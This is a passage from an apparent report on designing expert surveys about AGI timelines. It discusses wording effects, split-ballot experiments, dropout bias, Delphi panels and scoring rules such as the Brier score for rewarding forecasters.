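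The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's own report sets a good example by printing all five questions and giving separate figures for "agree" and "strongly agree", along with the share of respondents who chose the topic. The chapter on AGI does none of this for its 76% figure. With the redesigned question, readers would also need to know how many people answered each version and how many had no view.

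The range between the highest and lowest results tends to grow with the number of wordings, even when wording makes no difference. Suppose half of all researchers would give a certain answer under any wording. If 475 people were split between two versions, the gap between the results would average about 4 percentage points through chance alone. With six versions of 79 people each, the gap between the highest and lowest results would average about 14 points. Organisers should therefore report the standard error with the range, and decide which versions to include before they see any answers. Grace and colleagues registered their survey and analysis in advance, which would let readers check such a decision.

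### What the new question costs

The test, the list and the three questions total about 300 words. Reading them carefully and thinking about the answers might take four minutes, more than a quarter of the time an ESPAI respondent spends on the whole survey. To include them, the organisers would have to drop other topics or ask fewer people about each topic.

Long surveys also lose people. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on five or six questions, and Murphy and colleagues report that completions fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, though by only 4% after that. Dropouts can especially distort a split ballot if one version is longer. Suppose that 76% of people would doubt scaling under either version, and that one person in ten abandons the long one. The long version will show 73% doubting scaling if everyone who leaves is a doubter, and 84% if nobody who leaves is.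 The organiser could put the long definition on a page that everyone sees, and vary only the questions that follow. If the experiment varies the definition itself, the only remedy is to publish the number who dropped out of each version.

Changing a question's wording also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. Surveys can solve this by keeping the old wording for a random part of the sample, as Grace and colleagues did in 2023 with the 2022 wording of two questions. If 76% doubted scaling under the old wording and 62% under the new one in the same survey, analysts could add 14 points to later results from the new wording to compare them with earlier results from the old one. This works only if the gap stays at 14 points, so the old wording is worth repeating every few years.

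Splitting the sample evenly between the old and new questions measures the gap between their answers most precisely. An organiser who mainly wants answers to the new question can give the old one to only a fifth of the sample, which makes the standard error of the gap about 25% larger. Anyone outside AAAI who wanted to do this with AAAI's question would first need its full original wording, since AAAI's report prints only part of it.

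The most serious drawback is that a precise definition may miss what people care about. The work test excludes physical jobs and projects that take a year, and it doesn't measure whether an employer would trust a system to work unchecked. A system could pass while failing 20 of the 200 tasks, even if those 20 matter most. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that an AI that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields remain. Companies could also train their systems on O*NET tasks, so the panel would have to keep its selection secret.

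The work test is mainly useful for finding out whether two researchers disagree about the future or about what "AGI" means. For that reason, a random part of the sample should still get a loose question about AGI, with no definition. If the two groups give similar answers, the precise question has probably captured what people meant by AGI, or respondents skimmed the definition and answered about AGI in general. A few interviews would help to tell which.

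### RAND's proposal for standard questions

Sarma and colleagues also want the whole field to use standard question formats and standard rules for deciding whether an event has happened, to reduce framing effects and make forecasts easier to compare. They recommend conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different level of investment, because a government can't learn from a single probability what its choices would change. They also propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a track record.

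The conditional questions fit well with the design above, which already makes the path question conditional on a pass. The milestones fit too, since people who forecast a pass by 2040 could also forecast the best system's score at the end of 2027, and the organiser could check that forecast within a year or so.

If every organiser used ESPAI's question about tasks, differences between surveys would be much easier to interpret, because wording could no longer explain them. But every survey would share any distortion that wording causes, and the agreement between them would look like evidence that the forecast date was right. If each organiser instead assigned respondents at random to one of two or three standard wordings, the surveys would stay comparable and organisers could still measure how much the wording affects the answers.

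### Delphi panels

An organiser can let experts discuss the question instead of changing it. The best-known method is the Delphi panel, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for several rounds. In an early exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer had seven experts estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at the start and about twice the lowest by the end.

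Convergence like that may come from shared information or from people moving towards the middle, since the group's median is an anchor from a trustworthy source. Showing it to panelists would also preserve any effect of the question's wording. If the question about all occupations produces a median of 2116 in the first round, panelists will see 2116 in the second, while a panel that starts with the question about all tasks will see 2047. Two Delphi panels given different wordings could each reach a firm consensus on dates that are decades apart.

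Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues cite the tournament on threats to humanity discussed in the earlier section on anchors, in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate. They argue that decision-makers need to know what experts disagree about more than they need a consensus.

A Delphi panel's reasons may be more useful than its final median. If several experts explain in the first round that they gave a late date because of robots, the organiser can see that the question was unclear and rewrite it before the second round. LEAP works partly this way, since panelists write explanations and can compare their forecasts with others' when the organisers report results. But the organisers repeat a question after about a year instead of sending it back immediately for revision.

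### Prizes and predictions about other people

LEAP also rewards accuracy, which ESPAI does not. Besides about $167 per survey, experts can win prizes based on proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports r should expect a penalty of

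p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second term is zero only when the reported probability, r, equals the probability the researcher actually believes, p. A researcher who thinks a pass by 2040 has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 60%. If she reports 90% to show which side she is on, her expected penalty rises to 0.33.

The way the organiser turns scores into money can undo this. If only the best forecaster wins a prize, a panelist has to beat people who said 100%, so she may do better by exaggerating, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. Paying everyone in proportion to their score avoids the problem but leaves less money for each person. Delay is also a problem because, at 5% interest, a $100 prize due at the end of 2040 is worth about $50 today, and some panelists will doubt that anyone will be around to pay it.

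Organisers can pay forecasters without waiting until 2040 if they score them against each other. In reciprocal scoring, for instance, two groups each forecast the other's median answer, and the organiser pays whoever comes closest. Murphy and colleagues plan to try such methods on LEAP, though they used none in the first three waves.

When a survey rewards panelists for predicting what others will say, a panelist with good private reasons to disagree has to set them aside to win. Such rewards also can't correct a wording effect that everyone shares. If the word "occupations" makes most researchers think of distant dates, the winning forecast is a distant date. Prizes can make people read a definition carefully and answer honestly, but for an event as far off as general AI, the only way to learn how much the wording affected the answers is to ask the question with a second wording.
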